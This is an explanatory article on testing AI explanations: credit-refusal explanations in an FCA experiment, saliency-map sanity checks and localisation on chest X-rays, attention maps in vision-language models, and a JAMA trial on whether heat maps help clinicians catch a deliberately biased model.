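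| Features used | Only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and their effect on the chance of approval |
| Combined | The features used, with importance, effect, source and average |
| Combined with rule | The same, plus the exact rule behind the decision |

Every participant judged the same five credit card applications in random order. For each, they saw the applicant's profile, the outcome and a message from the lender containing the explanation. The researchers asked them to imagine being the applicant, told them to treat the profile as true, and warned them that the algorithm could make errors. Participants could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and earned money for each correct answer.

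To create the decisions, the researchers built a small decision tree from credit records. It predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. They labelled a decision wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction for that applicant. One approval and one refusal were right, and the other three decisions were wrong refusals:

- **Wrong input data.** The profile showed no debt collection accounts, but the lender's message showed one. This was the only error that participants could confirm by checking.
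- **Over-reliance on one feature.** The applicant did have one debt collection account, and the algorithm looked at nothing else. It ignored an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of their credit limit.
- **Ignored income.** The algorithm considered a late payment, 80% utilisation and the small share of credit already paid off, but not an income of £280,000.

The table gives the share of correct judgements and two attitudes for people who saw the full data list. The other columns show each group's difference from them in percentage points.

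| | Full data list | Features used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Right approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Right refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Over-reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
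| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining how the algorithm worked made people slightly better at spotting the data error, but it reduced their detection of the two logic errors by much more. The overall score understates this harm because it includes two correct decisions that nearly everyone accepted. For the three wrong refusals alone, average detection was about 73% with the full data list and 61% with the combined explanation and rule.

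Before the experiment, the researchers set five points as the smallest difference that would matter. By that standard, the 2-point gain on the data error and the overall losses of 3 and 4 points are negligible. The losses on both errors of logic exceed five points for all three of the more detailed explanations.

The high scores on the data error are weak evidence of how well people would spot errors in real credit files. Participants could see the true profile and only had to compare it with the lender's message. For those who saw only the features used, the message had a single row, which contained the mistake. Someone checking a real file might have to look through hundreds of entries and remember what each one should be.

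### Challenging a decision for the right reason

In the study reported in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the lender warned that it would reconsider a decision only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so participants who challenged a decision had to choose a reason from a list. Of those who saw the full data list and challenged the decision containing the data error, 69% correctly identified the data as wrong. The other 31% were right to challenge the decision but did not identify what was wrong with it.

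Multiplying these percentages by the detection rates gives the approximate share of all participants who both challenged the refusal and identified the error.

| Error | Full data list | Features used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 64% | 76% | 74% | 73% |
| Ignored income | 31% | 16% | 17% | 14% |

The trade-off is much clearer on this stricter measure. The more detailed explanations improved performance on the data error by about 10 points, rather than at most 2, but roughly halved performance on the ignored income. A lender that counted only challenges would have missed most of the benefit and some of the harm.

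The results for over-reliance are harder to interpret. Only 12% to 19% of those who challenged that decision chose the intended reason, while 79% said that the algorithm had failed to consider something important. But the intended reason also mentioned a failure to consider important information, so the 79% were hardly wrong. The FCA attributes the low figures to the similarity of the two errors. A tester should first try out the list of reasons on a few people to check that they can tell the options apart.

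### Comprehension questions can favour the wrong explanation

After the five decisions, participants answered three comprehension questions about the application that was correctly refused. One asked which change would most likely get the application accepted. The answer was to have fewer debt collection accounts, and 67% of people who saw the full data list got it right. The other groups scored 16 to 18 percentage points higher. The researchers expected this because only those groups had seen how important each feature was.

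A lender that used this question to choose between explanations would have rejected the full data list and might have picked the version with the rule, which was the worst at exposing the errors of logic. The question tests whether people have absorbed the information in the explanation, but to notice that the algorithm ignored income, they have to think about something the explanation leaves out.

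Participants also had to pick the right description of the algorithm's part in the decision. The lender's message said that the tool helped staff find risky applications and did not make decisions on its own. Only 46% of people who saw the full data list answered correctly, and the share was 12 points lower among those who also saw the rule. Perhaps the rule made the process look automatic because it ended in an instruction to reject the application. The remaining question was about the direction of a feature's effect, and 86% of people who saw the full data list answered it correctly. That figure is hard to use, because the main report describes a question about debt collection accounts and the annex prints one about annual income.

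Satisfaction was an even worse guide, because more than 90% of every group called the information important and helpful, so those answers hardly differed between explanations. Answers about whether people had enough information did differ, but they favoured the version with the rule.

Confidence also rose as accuracy fell, but participants rated how confident they would feel about disagreeing with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Someone could feel ready to argue with a lender and still fail to notice a wrong decision. The comparison is between groups, so it does not show that the most confident individuals made the most mistakes. It does show that an explanation can make people more willing to object but less likely to see the need. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) found more confidence without greater accuracy among professionals, in a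 study that included fraud analysts.

Earlier experiments also found that seeing how a model works can help people predict its output without helping them catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the workings of a model with two features were the best at guessing what it would predict. But when the model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see its workings corrected the price less than those who could not.

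### Why more explanation may have made people less critical

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses, one of which is that errors are harder to spot among more information. The full data list always had six rows, while the other explanations showed the data error in a table with only one row, which could account for the small improvement in detecting it. The researchers warn that this advantage could reverse if the algorithm used more features, because the more detailed explanations also have more columns.

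Their other hypothesis is that describing the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed it, but not whether it makes sense. In the over-reliance case, the rule was to reject anyone with a debt collection account. The applicant had one, so a participant who checked only whether the lender followed the rule would accept the refusal.

People did 6 points worse with the list of features used, which had three entries, than with the full data list, which had 18, so the amount of information cannot explain that result. The hypothesis about following the logic fits better, especially since the combined explanations with and without the rule were otherwise identical. Adding the rule reduced detection of over-reliance by 12 points and of the ignored income by 5, but made no difference to the right decisions.

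The rest of the gap may have a simpler explanation. The full data list showed the applicant's £280,000 income beside the £43,166 average for past applicants, with a warning that the algorithm did not always consider everything shown. The other explanations left income out of their tables because the algorithm had not used it. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but only one group saw it next to the average. The full data list may have done better because it showed this evidence against the decision, whether or not describing the logic also discourages criticism.

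The experiment could not separate these possibilities, but a lender could do so by giving two groups the same description of the logic and showing only one of them the unused data. A lender could also try two variations based on the apartment experiments. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added text pointing out that an apartment was unusual, people who saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes about as well as people who did not. In a separate experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. A lender could similarly ask applicants to review their records before showing them the reasons for a refusal.

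### What the scores leave uncertain

The answer key is debatable because a cautious lender might defend refusing the applicant whose income the algorithm ignored. That applicant had a late payment, had paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit, so some participants who accepted the refusal may have had good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that real lenders consider more than the risk of a missed payment.

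The algorithm also used the same rule for the correct refusal and the one based on over-reliance, rejecting each applicant solely for having a debt collection account. The correctly refused applicant had four such accounts, an income of £21,117 and 96% utilisation. Because the rule was the same, participants had to tell the decisions apart by judging how likely each applicant was to repay, so the task partly tested their views on lending.

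The mix of decisions favoured people who challenged refusals. Accepting the approval and challenging every refusal would have scored 80%, close to the 82% average for the full data list. Participants did not follow that strategy, since nearly all accepted the correct refusal. But that refusal was an easy case, and there was no correct refusal near the borderline. The full data list may have made people better at recognising errors, or readier to challenge any refusal that seemed doubtful.

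Belton and colleagues also lacked a group that received no explanation, because they thought it would be uninformative to have people judge decisions without knowing how the lender reached them. But a group that saw only the profile and the outcome would have shown whether any of the explanations was better than none, and whether the full data list helped or only did less harm than the others. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan approvals, included both of the missing comparison groups, one with no AI assistance and one that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. However, its participants were deciding on other people's applications.

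The participants in the FCA experiment were not real applicants. People who have just been refused credit have more at stake and may be quicker to believe that the lender is wrong. They know their income but may have forgotten an old account. Unlike the participants, they don't have a profile that is guaranteed to be true, and they aren't paid for a correct challenge, which takes time and may fail. These differences could make real applicants better or worse at finding errors.

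Two other recent studies do not show whether applicants can spot a wrong decision. *Preference for Explainable AI* involved real loans of $10,000, but its participants acted as loan officers rather than applicants. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people which of two pieces of feedback would be more useful to a customer. In one example, both pieces said that the bank would have refused even a much smaller loan, and one added that this was because the customer was 57. An applicant might well want to challenge a refusal based on age, but asking people which feedback is more useful does not show whether applicants would do so.

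*Explanation Navigator* (2026) comes closer to testing critical reading. It showed people a chart of what had affected an applicant's score and asked whether the chart contained enough information to answer particular questions about the result. A lender could use such questions to check whether applicants know what an explanation leaves out.

### Measuring whether people challenge the right decisions

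A lender's test should include several examples of each kind of error, along with right refusals, some of them close to the borderline. It can then compute, separately for each error,

$$D = P(\text{challenge}\mid\text{wrong refusal}) - P(\text{challenge}\mid\text{right refusal})$$

Suppose one letter leads people to challenge 80% of wrong refusals and 60% of right ones, while another leads them to challenge 60% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. People challenge more of the wrong refusals with the first letter, but D is only 20 points, compared with 50 for the second. A lender should report both rates and the difference, because a missed error and a pointless challenge have different consequences. It should also record whether people identify the error, since an objection on the wrong grounds may fail.

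Such a test needs many participants. The FCA's researchers calculated that they needed 2,215 people per explanation for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A lender with a few dozen volunteers could find confusing wording but could not reliably rank two similar letters.

The test should also include explanations that meet the legal standard. The full data list did best in the FCA experiment, but it probably would not satisfy the European ruling, because it does not tell applicants which of the listed data the algorithm used. The rule gives applicants much the same information as the counterfactual that the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested, but it made errors of logic harder to notice. A lender could list all the available data and mark the items that the algorithm used. That would meet the requirement to identify the data and still let applicants see if the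 algorithm had ignored their income, but the FCA did not test it.

The FCA's Consumer Duty gives British lenders a reason to run such tests, because it requires firms to test their communications with customers where appropriate. The FCA has no specific rule on explaining AI credit decisions, according to Belton and colleagues.

Invented records let the lender control the errors, but it should also study real refusals. It could invite recently refused applicants to review their letters and data, and investigate every mistake they report. Staff would have to check the same records independently to find the mistakes that applicants missed.

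## Chest X-rays: testing the heat maps that explain a diagnosis

No one can write down in advance the correct reasons for a credit refusal, but a radiologist can outline a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, and a tester can then check whether the heat map highlights the same area. This check measures plausibility, not faithfulness, so researchers have also tested whether the maps depend on the model at all and, more recently, whether hiding part of the image changes the model's answer.

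### How a saliency map is made

A diagnostic model takes the brightness of every pixel in an X-ray and computes a score for each finding, such as pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The simplest saliency map shows how sensitive one score is to each pixel:

$$E_{\mathrm{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Here x is the image and S is the score. If slightly brightening one pixel raises the score ten times as much as brightening another, the first pixel gets a value ten times as high. Because this gradient describes only tiny changes, it can miss what decided the result. Suppose a large dark area has already pushed the score almost as high as it can go. Changing one pixel there barely changes the score, so the area looks unimportant. A related method, integrated gradients, reduces this problem by adding up the gradients as a blank image turns step by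 step into the real one.

Grad-CAM works with larger areas. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which scan an image for patterns in a series of layers. The last of these layers produces coarse grids called feature maps, and each grid Aᵏ records where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM gives each pattern a weight, α_k, which is the gradient of the score averaged over the Z cells of its grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets any negative totals to zero:

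$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\mathrm{CAM}}=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

Suppose a grid of four cells has two patterns. The first has a weight of 0.5 and values of 4 at top left and 2 at bottom left. The second has a weight of −1 and values of 3 at top right and 1 at bottom left. The weighted totals are 2 at top left, −3 at top right and 0 in both bottom cells. Only the top left total is positive, so only that cell is highlighted. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the X-ray, which is why Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs rather than sharp outlines.

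### The model-randomisation test

A map that explains a trained model should change when someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and make the map again. (Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training.)
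3. Do the same to the next layer, leaving the previous one random, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

The researchers applied the test to a network that recognises objects in photographs and to smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, so both methods passed. The maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. The maps from these two guided methods looked convincing because they traced the edges of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar pictures.

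In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels so that a network could only memorise them. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation is the same whether the network was trained on the random diagnoses or the real ones, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

A method that fails either test cannot show what a model has learned. Passing both does not prove that a method's maps are accurate, because a map can change whenever the weights do and still highlight the wrong area.

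The test result can also depend on how the tester measures similarity. With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The maps still looked similar when the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but the correlation fell to zero almost at once when they included them. Even Grad-CAM stayed about as close to its original maps as the two failing methods when measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure.

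### Criticisms of the test

The main criticism is that the result depends on the images. A picture with a single object is a poor test because trained and untrained networks may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backprop both highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of an untrained network, so both passed. The paper found no reason in this kind of test to prefer one to the other.

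How the tester draws the random weights may also matter, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). But that study supports part of the original result, since every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

Adebayo and colleagues partly anticipated the criticism. They accept that even an untrained network's response to images reflects its design, so a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still carry information about that design. That is a fair defence of the map as a picture of the network's structure, but a doctor wants to know why a trained model reported pneumonia. The criticism is better treated as a reason for hospitals to run the test on their own X-rays instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed. Researchers still use the test on newer designs, as in *Disentangling Visual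 Transformers* (2025).

### Eight methods on two sets of chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods using 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and 14,863 for pneumonia. They set aside about a tenth of each set for testing, including 246 cases of pneumothorax and 601 of pneumonia.

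Their localisation test measures how well the map finds diseased pixels. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the expert's outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. Highlighting more of the image usually raises recall and lowers precision, so the researchers summarised the results across all cut-offs for highlighting as the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

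| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst saliency method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is a good baseline because it contains no information about the individual X-ray. It is a single template of where the disease usually appears, the same for every patient. Only XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions instead of separate pixels, significantly outperformed it. Grad-CAM did no better than the template on pneumothorax and did worse on pneumonia.

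For pneumonia, two of the smoothed methods located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained, and training made no significant difference to how well integrated gradients or Guided Backprop located it. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* similarly found that random maps sometimes beat established methods on one of its measures. Testers should therefore compare a heat map's localisation score with the scores of both a random map and a fixed template.

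The randomisation results partly contradict those from 2018, although Adebayo worked on both studies.

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Backprop | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
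| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

The images and networks differed, but the pass mark may also explain some of the reversals. Arun and colleagues compared each method's maps before and after randomisation. A method passed if these maps were less similar to each other than its maps of two different X-rays usually were. Suppose maps of two different X-rays typically have a similarity of 0.6 under one method and 0.2 under another. If both methods' maps have a similarity of 0.4 to the originals after randomisation, the first method passes and the second fails, although their maps changed equally. A hospital should report how much the maps changed as well as whether the method passed.

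### Repeatability of heat maps

Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice and used SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, to measure how similar the two sets of maps were. XRAI was the most repeatable method, at 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. Two separately trained networks for locating pneumothorax produced almost the same outlines, with a similarity of 0.976.

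XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets, so its maps may be stable partly because they follow the image and not the model. Low repeatability is not necessarily a fault, since two networks can learn to use different evidence, just as retrained credit models can. The same cross-check works here. The tester covers the area that each map highlights and runs both networks.

A localisation score can also depend on the training run. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied substantially in how well their heat maps overlapped with the regions experts had marked. A tester should therefore report the spread of scores over several runs.

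The remaining source of instability is the X-ray itself. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* describes a test of whether subtle changes to an image can produce misleading maps. The test used 191,229 chest X-rays, the researchers' own models and a vendor's prototype. As with credit models, testers should look for explanations that change while the score stays the same.

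### Heat maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Researchers often measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 100 squares of a grid and a map highlights 150, with 50 in common, the IoU is 50/(100 + 150 − 50) = 0.25. IoU depends on size as well as position, so a map that covers the whole outline but is twice as large scores only 0.5. The hit rate is less strict because it measures only how often the map's brightest point falls inside the outline.

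*XBench* (2025), a benchmark for newer models, cites CheXlocalize, a collection of outlined chest X-rays, as evidence of large gaps between heat maps and the regions experts draw. In the CheXlocalize study, researchers tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Matching that level of agreement is a harder test for a heat map than beating a template or a random map.

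Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 24% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap in IoU was largest for lung lesions, at 76%. Grad-CAM had the most trouble with small or irregular findings, as expected from a method that enlarges a coarse grid. But for two findings, it matched the reference outlines better than the second group did.

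The model was very good at recognising support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, it scored the first higher 97% of the time. Yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either Grad-CAM failed to show what the model had used, or the model had relied on something other than the device. The researchers say it is difficult to tell whether the model or the saliency method causes poor localisation.

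### What localisation can prove

If a hospital's staff place a distinctive letter in the corner of every X-ray and its patients are unusually sick, a model trained on images from several hospitals may learn that the letter predicts disease.

| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights the letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Model used the lesion** | Faithful, high overlap | Unfaithful, low overlap |
| **Model used the letter** | Unfaithful, high overlap | Faithful, low overlap |

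The overlap score measures whether the map highlights the lesion (the table's columns), but faithfulness also depends on whether the model used the lesion (the rows). If the tester already knows that the model used the lesion, low overlap is evidence that the map is unfaithful. Low overlap instead suggests a problem with the model when the tester already knows that the map is faithful. A tester who knows neither can conclude only that the map highlights a different area from the one the radiologist marked.

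*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that choosing a method for its agreement with people also produces more misleading explanations, which are convincing explanations of wrong predictions. A hospital that picked the method with the highest overlap would favour the bottom left cell of the table, where the map conceals the shortcut.

Real shortcuts can be medically meaningful. Arun and colleagues point out that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, because doctors insert one to treat it. But much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. A model that depends on tubes could do well on patients already under treatment and miss those who still need it. They also mention low lung volumes and the use of a portable X-ray machine, which may indicate that the patient is in hospital. These affect the whole image, so no highlighted area could describe them.

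For a hospital that only wants to locate disease, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to do that. Such a network may find the lesion reliably, but the outline it draws does not explain why a separate diagnostic model gave its answer.

### A planted-marker test

A tester can distinguish the cases in the table by deliberately adding a shortcut to the training data. The tester trains two models of the same design on the same X-rays, with a small letter added to the corner of some images. In the first model's training data, the letter appears on 95% of images with the disease and 5% of those without it. In the second model's data, it appears on half of each group, so it is useless for diagnosis.

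The tester then adds and removes the letter on new X-rays. The first model's scores should change sharply and the second's should hardly move. Without this check, no one knows whether the first model learned the shortcut. The next step is to keep marked X-rays on which removing the letter reverses the first model's answer but not the second's, and make heat maps for both models. If m_A(x) and m_B(x) are the shares of the heat that fall on the letter for the first and second models, the result is

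$$G=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[m_A(x)-m_B(x)\bigr]$$

Suppose the letter covers 1% of the image. A good method might put 40% of the heat on the letter for the first model and 1% for the second, giving G = 39 percentage points. The images are identical, so only the models can account for the difference. G would be about zero for a method that highlights the lesion for both models, however well it matched the radiologists, and for one that highlights the letter for both because of its sharp edges.

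The two-object experiment in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* comes close to this design. It trained one network to recognise a shape and another to recognise a digit in pictures that contained both, and each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to recognise. A planted letter makes the task more like radiology, but a method that finds a small, sharp letter might miss a faint or widespread shortcut. A hospital should therefore also try subtler changes, such as a slight difference in contrast on one side.

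The test checks only the saliency method. To check the model in use, the tester can cover real letters or tubes in a sample of X-rays and compare the effect on the score with that of covering patches of the same size elsewhere. If the letters affect the score but the maps do not highlight them, both the model and its explanations are faulty.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The earlier studies tested networks that score a fixed list of findings. A vision-language model instead takes an image and a typed question and answers in words. Its heat map often comes from attention, the internal weights that set how much the model draws on each part of the image as it writes.

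In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether attention shows which parts of a chest X-ray affect a model's answer. They divided each image into a grid, up to 16 by 16 squares, and covered one square at a time with grey. For each square, they recorded how far the model's margin in favour of its answer fell. They then used Spearman correlation to compare how this occlusion map and the attention map ranked the squares.

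| Model | Correlation between attention and occlusion | Occlusion effect inside the radiologist's box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.10 | 15% | 9% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.17 | 18% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.12 | 3% | 20% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.14 | 0.5% | 7% |

LLaVA-RAD's positive correlation is misleading because the model hardly used the image. It gave the same answer from the text alone 99.1% of the time. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes the same problem. If an answer did not depend on the image, no heat map can correctly show which part of the image led to it, so a tester should first check whether the model's answers depend on the image.

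The evidence more strongly suggests that attention is unrelated to the answer than that it is inversely related. On a second dataset, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. Covering one square at a time can also understate the importance of a large finding. An enlarged heart, for example, remains visible when one small part of it is covered. The same problem arose with the credit model that applied a penalty when either of two factors was adverse.

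Sadanandan and Behzadan blame the heat maps rather than the measures, because Grad-CAM maps from two conventional chest X-ray classifiers beat shuffled maps on every localisation measure. But the contrast with MedGemma is weaker than this suggests, because the brightest point of one classifier's map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, compared with 44–51% for the best MedGemma method. The published occlusion correlations leave out the classifiers, so they do not show whether Grad-CAM would have done better on that test.

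A model may use the right area on one set of images and not on another. The researchers tested CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, by comparing the effect of covering the radiologist's box with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect on one dataset, but on the other the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Testing only the cases where the outline matters

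*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make expert outlines more useful. The researchers asked six open models whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They kept only the questions where the model answered correctly, changed its answer when image-editing software removed the finding from the outlined region, and gave the same answer when the software altered the background. In these cases, the tester knows that the model needed something in the outlined region.

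The researchers then tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus, which divides the X-ray into named parts, such as the left lung, and covers each in turn. It then picks the part or group of parts that, when covered, most reduces the probability of the model's original output. The table gives the average IoU for some of the methods on three datasets when the models answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
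|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39% | 8% | 23% |
| Grad-CAM | 34% | 9% | 20% |
| Integrated gradients | 12% | 9% | 13% |
| Occlusion | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Asking the model to point to its evidence | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| MedFocus | 54% | 15% | 33% |

The score for gradient-weighted attention shows how IoU can mislead. Its boxes covered essentially all of every marked region, but on ImaGenome 61% of their area lay outside it. A box around the whole image would also cover every marked region, and its IoU would equal the share of the image that the experts had marked. When that share is large, a useless explanation can score well, so the comparators should include a box around the whole image. Scores also depend on the cut-off used to turn a map into a box. Choosing it separately for each model doubled the average IoU of integrated gradients from 13% to 26%, though MedFocus still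 led with 38%.

MedFocus may have had some advantage on ImaGenome because it takes its list of body parts from that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it was only about one percentage point ahead of ordinary occlusion. The marked region is also an imperfect standard for judging heat maps. A model may need only part of that region, and a map that correctly highlighted just that part would then get a lower IoU score.

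Only 2.3% of the questions passed the checks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, and 4.9% passed for a version trained on medical data. Some of the rest were answered incorrectly, and in others the editing software may not have fully removed the finding. But the benchmark still covers only the small minority of answers for which the researchers could confirm that the model needed the marked region, and a hospital would want to know about the others too.

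Xiong and colleagues used open models because computing heat maps from gradients or attention requires access to a model's internal workings. A hospital that rents a closed model cannot compute these maps. It could ask the model to mark its evidence, but this was among the worst methods in the study. The hospital can still test the model by withholding or altering the X-ray. *CheXthought* (2026) describes two such tests: asking for an interpretation without supplying an image, and blacking out the relevant region to count how often the model still reports the finding. A model that still reports an enlarged heart after the heart is blacked out needs fixing before anyone considers its heat maps. Whether good maps would improve doctors' decisions is a separate question.

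## Whether explanations help doctors catch a biased model

A heat map that correctly reveals a model's mistake protects patients only if the doctor recognises the mistake and rejects the advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has counted on doctors to do so, and asks developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues at the university tested this idea by giving clinicians a deliberately biased model. They published the results in JAMA in December 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

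### The JAMA study

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read short written cases (vignettes) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

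According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine vignettes came without AI to measure baseline accuracy, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps alongside the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biases. Each clinician saw only one of them, and the standard model made the predictions for the other two diagnoses.

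| Diagnosis | When the biased model always predicted it |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| COPD | Someone had applied a particular filter to the X-ray |

To simulate the pneumonia bias, the researchers trained a model to predict age and told clinicians it predicted pneumonia. Its heat maps mostly highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which changes with age. These maps were probably faithful to the model, and a clinician who understood one had good reason to disregard the prediction.

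### How much of the harm the heat maps undid

Without AI, 73% of the clinicians' diagnoses were correct. The table shows how much their accuracy changed from that baseline with each kind of help, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model (the figures in the table are rounded), but Healthcare Dive reports that the gain was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted a partial recovery when they registered the trial. A small benefit remains possible, so the university's statement that the explanations "did not help" slightly overstates the result. Even if the gain was real, clinicians with a biased model and a heat map still did nine points worse than with no AI.

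The biased models mainly lowered specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the clinicians correctly cleared. This fits the study's design, because each biased model raised false alarms about one group of patients. The heat maps did little to restore specificity.

A hospital that tested only the standard model would have seen heat maps raise the benefit of AI from 2.9 points to 4.4. It could easily have approved them as a safeguard without learning that they offered little protection when the model was wrong.

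### Why clinicians may have missed the warning

One possible reason is the format of the explanations. A heat map over the spine shows which part of the image the model relied on, but the clinician still has to work out that the model was using it to estimate age. A sentence such as "This model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80" would state the fault directly. Other studies suggest that format matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and others in which radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the individual X-ray than with ones based on typical examples. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of diagnosing genetic syndromes from faces, explanations gave no benefit beyond that of the AI's prediction, and participants complained about the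 saliency maps.

The clinicians may also have been unfamiliar with such images, since they treat patients rather than read scans all day as radiologists do, and the sample was younger than average. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought the explanations were obvious, because the model focused entirely on irrelevant areas, and was surprised that participants still relied on it. Experience with images probably helps, but it is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

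The vignette setting could have affected the results in either direction. No patient was at risk, so participants may have taken less care than they would on a ward, but they also had none of the interruptions of a hospital shift. Half of the AI vignettes used a biased model, and clinicians who see errors less often may be even less alert to them. But three vignettes gave participants little chance to notice that the model kept diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. A validator with hundreds of cases could spot that pattern without any heat maps.

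Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that it was a reason not to rely too heavily on AI and that researchers should look for better ways to train clinicians in AI's limits. Training would help mainly if unfamiliarity is the problem. Jabbour's first suggestion, to find biased models before anyone uses them, works under all three readings, so a hospital should not wait for the dispute to be settled before checking its models.

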